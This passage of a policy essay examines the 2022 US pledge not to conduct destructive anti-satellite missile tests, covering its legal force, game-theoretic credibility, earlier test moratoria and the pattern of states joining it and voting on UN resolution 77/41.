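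A conditional pledge must also carry a threat that rivals would mind. If Russia had tested again and the United States had responded with its own test, the debris would have endangered American satellites as well as Russian ones. With a conditional pledge, Washington would have been threatening something it did not want to do, and a single foreign test would have ended the pledge. Conditions make more sense when the act gives a country a real advantage and rivals would suffer if that country resumed it.

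### Test or use

A pledge never to strike a satellite, even in war, would protect far more than a pledge not to test anti-satellite missiles, because a war could destroy many more satellites than the one lost in a test. The American government kept the option of wartime strikes, and the McGill commentary suggests that it may well have reserved the right to use these missiles in self-defense against an armed attack.

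There are still good reasons to start with tests. A state can show every day in peacetime that it is not testing, but it cannot prove that it will keep a promise about wartime until a war comes, when the temptation to break it is greatest. Militaries are also more willing to give up testing a weapon than the weapon itself. Finally, a test ban discourages use somewhat, because a state that has never hit a satellite will be less sure that it can.

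The military may have its own reasons for restraint in war. In a January 2024 white paper quoted by the Secure World Foundation, General Chance Saltzman, the head of the U.S. Space Force, warned that debris from a full-scale destructive conflict would endanger the space capabilities American forces depend on. But this was strategic advice, which a later commander can change without breaking a promise.

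### When a promise becomes law

A treaty creates legal duties, but in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the forum for negotiating one on space weapons had been deadlocked for years. A policy statement is quick to make and leaves the government freer to change its policy later. International law also recognizes an intermediate option, a unilateral declaration that binds the state making it. The leading case on such declarations also concerned weapons tests.

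From 1966, France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, mainly at Mururoa, about 6,000 km east of the Australian mainland. In May 1973, Australia sued at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, and New Zealand brought a parallel case. France did not appear. In June, the Court directed France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France then carried out two more series of tests (International Court of Justice, 1974).

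During 1974, however, French leaders began to say publicly that the tests would end. The president said that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, the defense minister said much the same on television, and the foreign minister told the General Assembly that France was ready to continue underground. In July, Australia's attorney-general told the judges that the first of these statements, a communiqué from the president's office, could not be read as "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking".

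The International Court of Justice held in *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, decided in December 1974, that France had bound itself. Under the judgment, a state that makes a public declaration intending to be bound by it has a legal duty to act accordingly, even if it receives nothing in return and no other state accepts the declaration or replies to it. The Court based this duty on good faith. It also held that France had not kept an arbitrary power to reconsider. *Word Made Law*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, reproduces the central passage of the judgment.

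The judges then found, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim "no longer had any object", according to the summary in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*, and never decided whether the tests were lawful. Finding a binding promise let the Court close a difficult case against a government that had not appeared, which is one reason to be careful about extending its reasoning to other statements.

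A smaller panel of the same Court was much more cautious in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his government would comply with a mediation commission's decision even if it ran the frontier through Bamako, Mali's capital. The judges declined to treat this as a legal promise. They said that whether such a statement is binding "all depends on the intention of the State in question." They reasoned that France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with its opponents in 1974 without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so a unilateral declaration was its only practical way to commit itself. Mali and Burkina Faso, however, could have signed an ordinary agreement.

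The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew the cases together in ten Guiding Principles, which are not themselves a treaty. The ones that matter most here are these:

- A declaration can create a legal duty if a state makes it publicly and shows a will to be bound.
- Its effect depends on its content, on the circumstances, and on how other states reacted.
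- Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office. Other officials may do so within their own field if the state has authorized them.
- The terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt about their scope, the narrower reading applies.
- A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily.

The Commission warns about reservations in its commentary. In 1995 the five recognized nuclear powers assured states without nuclear weapons that they would not use such weapons against them, in some cases with exceptions. Many of those states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the Commission thought the content of the statements supported their doubts.

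### Did the United States bind itself in 2022?

Several lawyers think the pledge created a binding legal obligation. Carpanelli relies on the verb "commit", the precise starting date, the specific kind of test, and the fact that other governments welcomed the statements as real commitments. The McGill commentary and Boley and Byers reach the same conclusion. A vice president is not on the Commission's list of officials who can bind a state by virtue of their office. But Harris chaired the National Space Council and spoke for the United States on a subject in her charge, so her authority is not the main difficulty.

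Harris may not have intended the pledge to be legally binding. In the same speech she described norms as "common understandings of what is right, what is wrong, and what is acceptable", which sounds more like social convention than law. She said that the United States would establish a norm in the months ahead, and she never mentioned a legal obligation. Volynskaya cites a 2021 American intelligence report that separates "international norms" from binding "international legal norms", though she cautions that the report is hardly an official position. Carpanelli's evidence from other governments is also weaker than it looks, because a government can welcome a political promise just as warmly as a legal one.

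Whether the pledge is legally binding depends largely on which judgment one follows. Harris's statement would probably be binding under the 1974 judgment, which held France to its leaders' statements even though they never used the word "binding" either. Under the 1986 judgment, a judge would ask why the United States had not made a formal agreement if it wanted to be bound. The United States could answer that talks had been blocked for years. But it had long resisted binding limits on such weapons, which suggests it chose a declaration partly because a declaration was less binding than a treaty. The more natural reading is that it made a political commitment, although the view that it made a legal one is respectable.

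A state can specify in its pledge whether it intends to be legally bound. Of the 35 states in Volynskaya's study, only Germany expressly ruled out legal force, calling its pledge a "politically binding voluntary commitment". Egypt did the opposite in 1957, when it promised to keep the Suez Canal open. In its declaration, it referred to "the obligations therein", called the document an international instrument, and provided for its registration with the United Nations. The United States used neither kind of language, so it could sound firm abroad without having to defend a new legal obligation at home.

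Even a legally binding pledge would bind only the state that made it. It can still help to create customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast belonged to the United States. Other states made similar claims, and Carpanelli notes that a customary rule formed within a short time. But Truman had claimed a right that other coastal states were glad to claim, whereas states that make the 2022 pledge give something up. A state that openly and persistently objects while a customary rule is forming can also avoid being bound by it.

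### How a later president could end it

A U.S. president could easily end the pledge. The White House made it without a treaty or an act of Congress, so a president could withdraw it in a speech, the way Harris announced it. The Secure World Foundation evidently saw this risk in 2025, when it urged U.S. leaders to keep the moratorium "as a matter of U.S. policy". If the pledge is only political, withdrawal breaks no legal duty, and Volynskaya warns that even an ordinary change of administration could then be used to justify it.

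If the pledge is legally binding, a president would need a better reason to withdraw from it. The Commission lists three factors for judging whether a withdrawal is arbitrary: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Harris said nothing about revocation, which favors the view that the United States cannot withdraw at will.

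Reliance is harder to show because most of the thirty-seven other states that had made the pledge by January 2025 could not have carried out the tests it rules out. New Zealand's foreign minister, for example, said her country had no such capability and was not seeking one. Operators who launched satellites expecting less debris might have a better claim to have relied on the American promise, although the duty is owed to states.

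The United States could cite a new Russian or Chinese test as a change of circumstances that justifies revoking the pledge. This is the obvious argument, but not a very convincing one, because the United States made the pledge five months after a Russian test, without first asking Russia to stop, and so had plainly accepted the risk of another. War would be a stronger ground, but the pledge covers only testing, so a president could fire at an enemy's satellite without revoking it.

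A court is unlikely to settle the pledge's legal force. The United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another state would struggle to bring a case. A president might not need to announce a withdrawal from the pledge. The government could shoot down a failing satellite, call it a safety measure as it did in 2008, and maintain that the pledge still stood.

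If the United States ended the pledge, it would still face some legal limits on such tests. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with due regard for the interests of others, and to consult before any activity that the acting state has reason to believe could cause harmful interference. Carpanelli argues that a destructive test without prior consultation would breach Article IX. But the duty to consult does not stop a state from testing afterward, and none of the four states that have destroyed satellites has accepted that the treaty forbids it to do so again.

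## Making the pledge believable

When a state promises restraint, its rivals have to ask whether it would have made the same promise while planning to break it. If so, the promise gives them no information about its plans. Economists and political scientists have found that whether this worry is justified depends mostly on what the state could gain by breaking its word.

### When words are enough

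Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) thought other economists were wrong to assume, as they sometimes did, either that such talk would lead people to a good outcome or that nobody would believe it.

A simple game shows why. Two states each decide whether to test an anti-satellite missile, without knowing what the other will do. The table rates each outcome for the state making the choice, and higher ratings are better.

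| | Rival refrains | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Test | 2 | 1 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome because it keeps test debris out of orbit. If only one state tests, it gets a proven weapon but leaves debris in orbits it uses, while the other state faces the debris without gaining a weapon. If both test, both have proven weapons, but there is even more debris.

If the rival will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 3*p* on average and testing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Refraining is therefore better when *p* is above one half. A state that thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to refrain expects 1.2 from refraining and 1.4 from testing, so it tests. If an announcement raises its estimate to 60 percent, it expects 1.8 from refraining and 1.6 from testing, so it refrains. The announcement changes the outcome without changing the payoffs. It also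 gives the state that made it more reason to expect restraint in return, and therefore to keep its own promise.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this reasoning. A state that intends to test still wants its rival to refrain, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. It would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so in his view the promise "conveys no information about what the players will do". Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this conjecture in the laboratory and found that announcements helped players coordinate on the better outcome when they were made before acting. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared people who could send messages with people who could see their opponent's previous move. Both groups cooperated more than players who knew nothing about their opponents. Messages worked better in the games where theory expects people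 to tell the truth, and past behavior worked better in the others.

The result changes if testing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Testing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one more than the 3*p* from refraining. The state tests even if it is certain that its rival will not, so no announcement helps. Between these two cases, the state needs more confidence in its rival as the payoff from testing alone rises. If that payoff is 2.5, the state must think its rival more than two-thirds likely to refrain, and if it is 3, even certainty only makes the two choices equal. Game theorists call the version with a payoff of 4 a prisoner's dilemma and the version with a payoff of 2 a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. An AI company that promises to slow down while its competitors race ahead also needs to know which of these games it is in.

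### When a promise has to cost something

Words alone are much less credible when a state would gain by misleading its rival. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed this for threats. In its model, one state decides how much to take from another, which can then fight or give way. Before that decision, the threatened state may announce what it would fight for. If the other state took less whenever the announcement sounded tough, every threatened state would sound tough, including one that had no intention of fighting. The announcement would then carry no information, and the other state would ignore it.

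Fearon's main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but Germany could not tell. A state promising restraint is instead tempted to seem more peaceful than it is, and other states have the same difficulty judging whether it is sincere.

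A state can make its pledge more believable with a costly signal, a statement or act that would hurt it if it did not mean to keep its word. The signal must be harder on dishonest states than on honest ones, since observers can't tell them apart by an act that both would willingly take. Fearon lists five common ways to make a foreign policy announcement costly: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and creating a domestic political penalty for going back on it. Most of these suit a state that wants to look ready to fight, and only the domestic penalty transfers easily to a promise to hold back. He adds that reputation can also make words credible if the same states meet often enough in similar situations.

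*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes sinking costs, which a leader incurs immediately, from tying hands, which creates costs that a leader incurs only after breaking a commitment. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types by separating when the state incurs a cost from whether the cost depends on its later actions. The table shows what each type would look like for a test moratorium.

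| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Dismantling launchers |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Promising so publicly that a test would be humiliating |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Hosting foreign monitors every year |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

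Quek then tested all four in controlled experiments. Small sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal no more credible than one with no cost, and credibility rose sharply only when these costs were high. Even small reducible costs, however, made a signal more credible. These results should discourage a government that hopes to gain some trust with a small sacrifice, because the most natural sacrifices for a moratorium are of the types that have to be large.

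### How large the first step should be

Fearon's work is mostly about threats, but the same idea applies to reassurance. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk to cooperate than untrustworthy states are. In his model, two states meet twice, and the second meeting matters more. Each state knows its own intentions but not the other's. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, and a hostile state prefers the reverse. After the first meeting, each state revises its opinion of the other.

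*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives payoffs for the model. Its benign state has the payoffs in the first table above, minus one each. Its hostile state gets 2 for exploiting a cooperative rival and only 1 for mutual cooperation. We can use these numbers to work out how big the first step has to be. Suppose each state thinks the other is only 20 percent likely to be benign. The table gives the expected total over both rounds, assuming that only benign rivals cooperate in the first round and that everyone takes this cooperation as proof of good intentions.

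| Size of first step, compared with second | Benign state: cooperate or defect | Hostile state: cooperate or defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.36 or 0.02 | 0.34 or 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 0.20 or 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.20 |
| 100 percent | 0 or 0.20 | −0.20 or 0.40 |

If the benign state in the middle row cooperates, it has a one-in-five chance of getting 2 and a four-in-five chance of getting −1, an average of −0.4. The first step is half size, so this becomes −0.2. In the second round, it has a one-in-five chance of meeting a benign partner and getting 2, which adds 0.4. The total is 0.2, compared with 0.1 if it defects at the start.

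If the first step is tiny, a hostile state cooperates too, because it gives up almost nothing and can exploit a trusting partner afterward. If the first step is as large as the second, even a benign state is afraid to take it. Between these extremes, only the benign state cooperates, so each state's choice reveals its intentions. With these payoffs and this level of trust, the first step must be worth between 40 and about 67 percent of the second. With less trust, the workable range is narrower and lower, but it never disappears. This is Kydd's central claim against theorists who think states must always assume the worst of each other.

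Yoder and Haynes tested the model with human players in a laboratory. Benign players identified each other best when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But the effect was much smaller than in the model, needless conflict between benign players remained common, and low initial trust made cooperation considerably harder. The players also knew from the rules exactly what everything was worth, information that foreign ministries don't have.

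### What the American pledge cost

The United States gave up very little in April 2022, since it already knew its weapon worked and had not destroyed a satellite since 2008. This corresponds to the 10 percent row in Kydd's model, where a hostile state would make the same promise.

A rival can therefore read the pledge as an attempt to lock in an advantage. The United States already had its test data and was asking other states to do without. A state that had never hit a satellite would give up far more by joining. The argument has force, and people who want to keep the ban on nuclear tests use a version of it. *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) quotes experts who agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The same prospect that gives American officials a reason to keep the ban could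 lead Chinese officials to resent it.

Global Security Review made the opposite complaint, that Washington had forfeited something major. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, and the evidence favors the view that the United States gave up little. Other governments can still believe that it will not test, precisely because it has no use for a test. Suppose that refraining alone is worth 2 to the United States instead of 0. It then does better by refraining whatever its rival does, so it is simply announcing what it would do anyway. But the pledge cannot persuade Russia or China that the United States has peaceful intentions in space generally. The United States kept the missile and every other means of attack, so nothing in its behavior distinguishes it from a state with worse plans.

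The best defense of the pledge is that it did not need to prove good character, because in the first game the states already want the same result and lack only an expectation that the other will hold back. An announcement can supply that expectation and identify the act to avoid, as Schelling's focal points do. Whether the first game describes 2022 depends on what another test would be worth to Russia, China, India and any newcomer. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a test is worth little to a state with good missile interceptors, in which case an announcement could help. If a government values the political display highly enough, the prize is nearer 4 and the American promise, though accurate, does not help.

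The pledge became harder to break as other governments joined, since each one made an American test more embarrassing. This tied the United States' hands to some extent, and any legal duty that the pledge created would tie them further. The backlash at home would probably be modest, as few voters follow anti-satellite policy. States often prefer not to tie their hands tightly anyway, because they cannot foresee which commitment they will regret.

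### Earlier halts and how they ended

Governments have announced similar halts since the 1950s, and the results varied widely.

| Announcement | Response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958: no nuclear tests | The United States and Britain finished their own tests, then stopped from 31 October 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 |
| United States, June 1963: no tests in the atmosphere while others refrain | Treaty signed in August 1963 | Still in force as a treaty |
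| United States, November 1969: no biological weapons | Treaty opened for signature in 1972 | The American renunciation stands, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Soviet Union, August 1983: not first to put anti-satellite weapons in orbit | American test in September 1985, then a ban on further tests by Congress | Moscow declared itself free in 1985 but destroyed no satellite until 2021 |
| Soviet Union, August 1985: no nuclear tests | The United States went on testing | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
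| Soviet Union, France and United States, 1991–92: no nuclear tests | Britain and China stopped too, China only in 1996 | Still in place among the five recognized nuclear powers, under strain |

### Nuclear tests before 1963

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. Washington dismissed the announcement as propaganda and went ahead. By late August the American series was nearly over, and scientists from both blocs, meeting in Geneva, had agreed that a network of instruments could detect most tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year if the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a treaty. The Soviet Union, which considered the Western tests to have released it from its pledge, resumed testing for a few weeks that autumn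 and stopped in the first days of November. None of the three countries tested again for nearly three years.

The three countries never signed a joint agreement to halt testing. Eisenhower let the formal American commitment lapse at the end of 1959, though he promised to give notice before testing again. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

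The Soviet Union broke the halt on 1 September 1961 with almost no warning and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion in history. So many tests take a long time to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been at work while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until the following spring. Afterward, many American officials distrusted any moratorium that leaves the capability in place, because a side that secretly prepares gets a head start.

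President John F. Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, when he said in a speech that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. The United States and the Soviet Union had both completed very large test series the year before, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July 1963. They had disagreed over how many inspections a complete ban would need, and they avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that was hard to detect from abroad.

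### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, to more than eighteen months, while the Reagan administration carried out more than twenty tests. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had sped up its testing beforehand, and they doubted that they could detect small Soviet tests. They also wanted to develop new warheads and explore a nuclear-powered laser for missile defense.

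Gorbachev then addressed this doubt by letting American seismologists, working with a private environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in the summer of 1986. Moscow had resisted foreign monitors on its territory for decades, so admitting them was a bigger concession than making a speech, and a government planning secret tests there would have had good reason to avoid it. The step persuaded some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, provided the Soviet Union also refrained. House leaders dropped the measure in October, before a summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, to avoid weakening the president's position. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

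A more credible signal therefore did not win over the administration. It objected that Gorbachev might be lying, but it also wanted to go on testing even if he was telling the truth, and no signal of his sincerity could change that.

### The moratorium since 1992

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990. Gorbachev declared a new one-year halt in October 1991, and France announced its own in April 1992. The US Congress responded by attaching a nine-month halt to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed in October 1992. His successor, Bill Clinton, kept extending the halt. Britain also had to stop testing because it had been using the US site in Nevada.

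China kept testing until July 1996, then declared a moratorium weeks before the test ban treaty opened for signature. France resumed testing in September 1995, carried out six explosions despite worldwide protests, and then stopped permanently. India and Pakistan each tested in May 1998 and announced moratoria soon afterward. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

This history suggests that a state that is behind may well accept a halt that favors the leader, but often only after it has done enough of the banned activity for its own purposes. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests by 1992, and China stopped after about 45. China finished the warhead designs it most wanted, then accepted a permanent American lead in test data. Presumably it decided that further tests were not worth the diplomatic consequences.

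The moratorium on nuclear testing has come under heavy pressure since late 2025, when President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had instructed the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Both countries deny testing, although the State Department has voiced doubts about them since 2019. Russia's deputy foreign minister replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Russia had made a similar promise in 2023, when it withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reported that the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov more recently called for strict observance of the voluntary national moratoria, but thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests.

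Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that oversees the test ban treaty, warned in April 2026 that one test would lead to others in a spiral that might never stop. At the end of August he told the General Assembly that Tonga's ratification had brought the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

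By early October 2026 none of the five recognized nuclear powers had openly resumed testing, but the argument about secret tests continued. On 30 September NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to American allegations about China. In a decoupled test, a state explodes a small device inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Floyd maintains that the treaty's monitoring network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere. But if governments believe that rivals are conducting tests that instruments can't detect, a promise not to test loses much of its value, even if everyone is keeping it.

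### The Soviet anti-satellite halt

Yuri Andropov made his 1983 promise about anti-satellite weapons to a group of visiting American senators. The Soviet Union had spent fifteen years testing a co-orbital weapon that exploded near its target, while the United States was still developing a missile launched from an F-15, which would be faster and harder to track. The Reagan administration suspected that Moscow wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. The American pledge would attract the same suspicion four decades later. In 1984 the administration told Congress that it had found no further limit on such weapons that would serve the interests of the United States and its allies.

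The administration's only shot at a satellite came in September 1985. In December, Congress forbade the Air Force to test the weapon against any object in space unless the president certified that the Soviet Union had tested again. In 1986 the Air Force fired two more missiles, aiming them at the infrared light of stars. Congress renewed the ban, costs rose, and the Air Force canceled the program in 1988.

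Andropov therefore failed to persuade the American administration, but he partly succeeded with Congress. The American law was conditional, like his promise, but its condition was better defined. It depended on whether the Soviet Union had tested a dedicated anti-satellite weapon against an object in space, which American sensors could observe. Without signing an agreement, both governments refrained from such tests for more than twenty years.

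### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, including for retaliation, and limited American work on them to defensive research. A few months later he extended the renunciation to toxins. His advisers had concluded that biological weapons were unpredictable, added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and would attract poorer states because they were cheap, so this halt also suited the country making it.

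After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973 and turned much of its main biological weapons laboratory in Maryland over to cancer research. These were sunk costs, and they were public. The Soviet Union had been insisting on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but dropped that condition in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Judged only by signatures, few unilateral pledges have been more successful.

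The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own program in secret, partly behind a civilian organization, Biopreparat, that it set up soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, said after he defected that he and his colleagues had never believed the American renunciation and had assumed that the United States was cheating too.

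Biological weapons research is hard for outsiders to detect. A laboratory making a vaccine can look like one making a weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Soviet leaders could sign it without giving anything up, so their signature was what game theorists call cheap talk. They could also discount Nixon's destruction of his stocks, because the United States could have hidden others. Even a large sacrifice reassures a rival only if the rival can verify that nothing has replaced what was given up.

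### Which announcements got an answer

In most of these cases, a rival joined when it had little left to gain from further testing. The United States joined in 1958 once its summer series was almost complete, and France and China stopped for good in 1996 after final test series. In 1983 and 1985 the United States was in the middle of programs it valued, and it refused to join. An announcement seldom makes further testing less valuable to a rival, but it can give a government that has nearly finished a reason to stop now and a way to present stopping as cooperation.

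The response to a moratorium also came several times from someone other than the government it addressed. Congress banned anti-satellite tests in 1985 and halted nuclear tests in 1992, both times against the president's wishes. Fearon's bargaining model treats each state as a single actor, and he notes that it leaves out political costs at home. These cases suggest that a pledge's effect on politics inside the rival country may matter more than the information it gives the rival's leaders, because domestic opponents of the weapon can cite it. This works only if the legislature can cut off funds, and in 2022 neither Russia nor China had a legislature that would do so against its leadership.

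Reciprocal commitments were more reliable when violations were easy to see. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and strikes on satellites are hard to hide, and the halts on them either held for decades or ended openly. States also signed the biological weapons treaty, but a violation stayed hidden for twenty years.

Six cases are too few to separate these influences from the political climate. The responses of 1963, the early 1970s and 1991–92 came when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving, and the refusals of 1983 and 1985 came during or just after one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Better relations may have produced both the pledges and the responses. If so, the American announcement of April 2022 was badly timed, since it came less than two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

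The United States could still make its pledge more believable without waiting for better relations. Congress could write the ban into law, as it did in 1985, so that a president could not end it alone. The military could also tell other governments in advance about missile-defense tests outside the atmosphere and invite them to watch. This would cost little and help show that the targets were not satellites.

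## Getting other states to join

After the Vandenberg speech, the United States invited other governments to make the same commitment individually and asked the UN General Assembly to recommend it to all states. The Assembly did so within eight months, by 155 votes to 9. Governments were much slower to make the pledge themselves. Thirty-seven had followed the United States by January 2025, and a European Union count in August 2026 shows no increase.

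### The order in which states pledged

Canada was the first other state to join, in May 2022. Maryse Ducharme, a space adviser in its defense department, later explained that destructive tests are easy to recognize and attribute and do a great deal of harm, SpaceNews (2023) reported. The dates below come mainly from *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (Bugos, 2022), The Diplomat (2022), and *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023), a study of how states reached their positions.

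| Date | New adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | United States | 1 |
| May 2022 | Canada | 2 |
| July 2022 | New Zealand | 3 |
| September 2022 | Japan, Germany | 5 |
| October 2022 | United Kingdom, South Korea | 7 |
| By the end of November 2022 | Australia, Switzerland, France | 10 |
| By April 2023 | Netherlands, Austria, Italy | 13 |
| Summer 2023 | The other 22 members of the European Union | 35 |
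| October 2023 | Norway, Costa Rica | 37 |
| By January 2025 | One more | 38 |
| August 2026 | None | 38 |

More than half of the adopters joined through a single document. The EU's member states made the commitment jointly in a paper for a UN working group in June 2023, and the press reported it in August. An EU spokesperson explained that the member states, not the EU, had made the commitment, because the EU has no power over such matters. Lithuania also issued its own statement in July 2023.

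Recruitment then almost stopped. The campaign gained 36 states in its first eighteen months and one in the following three years. Azcárate Ortega and Samson counted 38 committed states in early 2025, and the EU cited the same number when it welcomed the commitments at the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026, The Brussels Times reported.

Sooi observed that the first 37 states to make the pledge were all Western states or their allies, although Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948, fits that description only loosely. Many had nothing to give up. Austria said in its pledge that it had never developed the capability, according to *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*, and the German Federal Foreign Office noted that Germany had never carried out such a test. Japan is an exception, because its navy carries interceptors of the same family as the one the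 United States fired at the satellite USA-193 in 2008.

Four states have destroyed a satellite with a missile. The United States has made the pledge, but China, India and Russia have not.

### Resolution 77/41

The United States introduced a draft resolution at the UN in September 2022. In its three operative paragraphs, the General Assembly calls on all states to commit not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite tests, describes that commitment as an urgent first measure to prevent damage to the space environment, and asks states to work on further steps that could contribute to legally binding agreements. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so voting yes did not commit a state to refrain from testing.

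Every UN member sits on the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly. On 1 November 2022 the committee approved the draft resolution by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions (Foye and Hernández, 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*). On 7 December the Assembly adopted it as resolution 77/41 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

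- **Against:** Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria.
- **Abstaining:** India, Laos, Madagascar, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Togo and Zimbabwe.

Two governments changed position in the five weeks between the two votes. The Central African Republic went from yes to no, and Uganda from abstaining to yes. North Korea did not vote, although it usually opposes resolutions sponsored by the United States.

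Harris welcomed the vote as helping to establish an international norm. But Audrey Schaffer, who directed space policy at the National Security Council, told a conference in June 2023 that the vote did not commit anyone, and that a real norm needed "a critical mass of nations to actually make the commitment." Thirteen had done so by then. About three-quarters of the states that voted for the resolution still have not made the pledge it recommends.

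### Sooi's study of the votes

Ching Wei Sooi tried to find out why. During an eight-week summer fellowship in 2023, he collected official statements and interviewed people from Canada, China, the Philippines, Russia and South Africa. He also interviewed three people who asked him not to name their countries. Two were from Western states and one was from a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states that are not formally part of any great-power bloc. Nigeria's representative answered in writing. Each interviewee received five core questions, and some answered six more. Sooi sorted the answers by theme.

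The interview sample is small and uneven. It includes two of the nine states that voted against the resolution and none of the nine that abstained, so Sooi's account of the abstainers comes from their speeches. He calls his Chinese and Russian interviewees "experts", and their opinions may not be those of their governments. His explanation of why supporters failed to pledge depends mostly on three or four people, one of whom spoke in a personal capacity.

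The publisher, the Secure World Foundation, also had a stake in the subject. It had helped the United States brief diplomats about the tests, and Brian Weeden, who had welcomed the American pledge, mentored the author, Sooi. Sooi still sets out the opponents' case at length, and an equally full account is hard to find elsewhere.

### Why so many states voted yes

Concern about debris was the main reason states were persuaded to join. Every interviewee except the Russian expert expressed this concern. Brazil and the Philippines argued that debris threatens developing countries more than rich ones, because a country with one or two satellites has little equipment to track fragments and may be unable to move its satellites out of the way. Nigeria's representative added that losing a satellite would interrupt public services and waste a very large investment. Rich spacefaring states worried more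 about military risks, including the chance that one state would mistake another's test for the start of an attack.

The resolution's wording also helped. It restricts an act, not a technology, which mattered to the United States, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and the Philippines. An official from an allied state told Sooi that the Americans wanted to keep "a certain flexibility to operate in space" and had chosen the words "destructive" and "direct-ascent" for that reason. Many governments that would have liked a wider ban accepted this one as a first step. Austria, Germany, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom asked for more, such as a ban on every deliberate act that creates debris.

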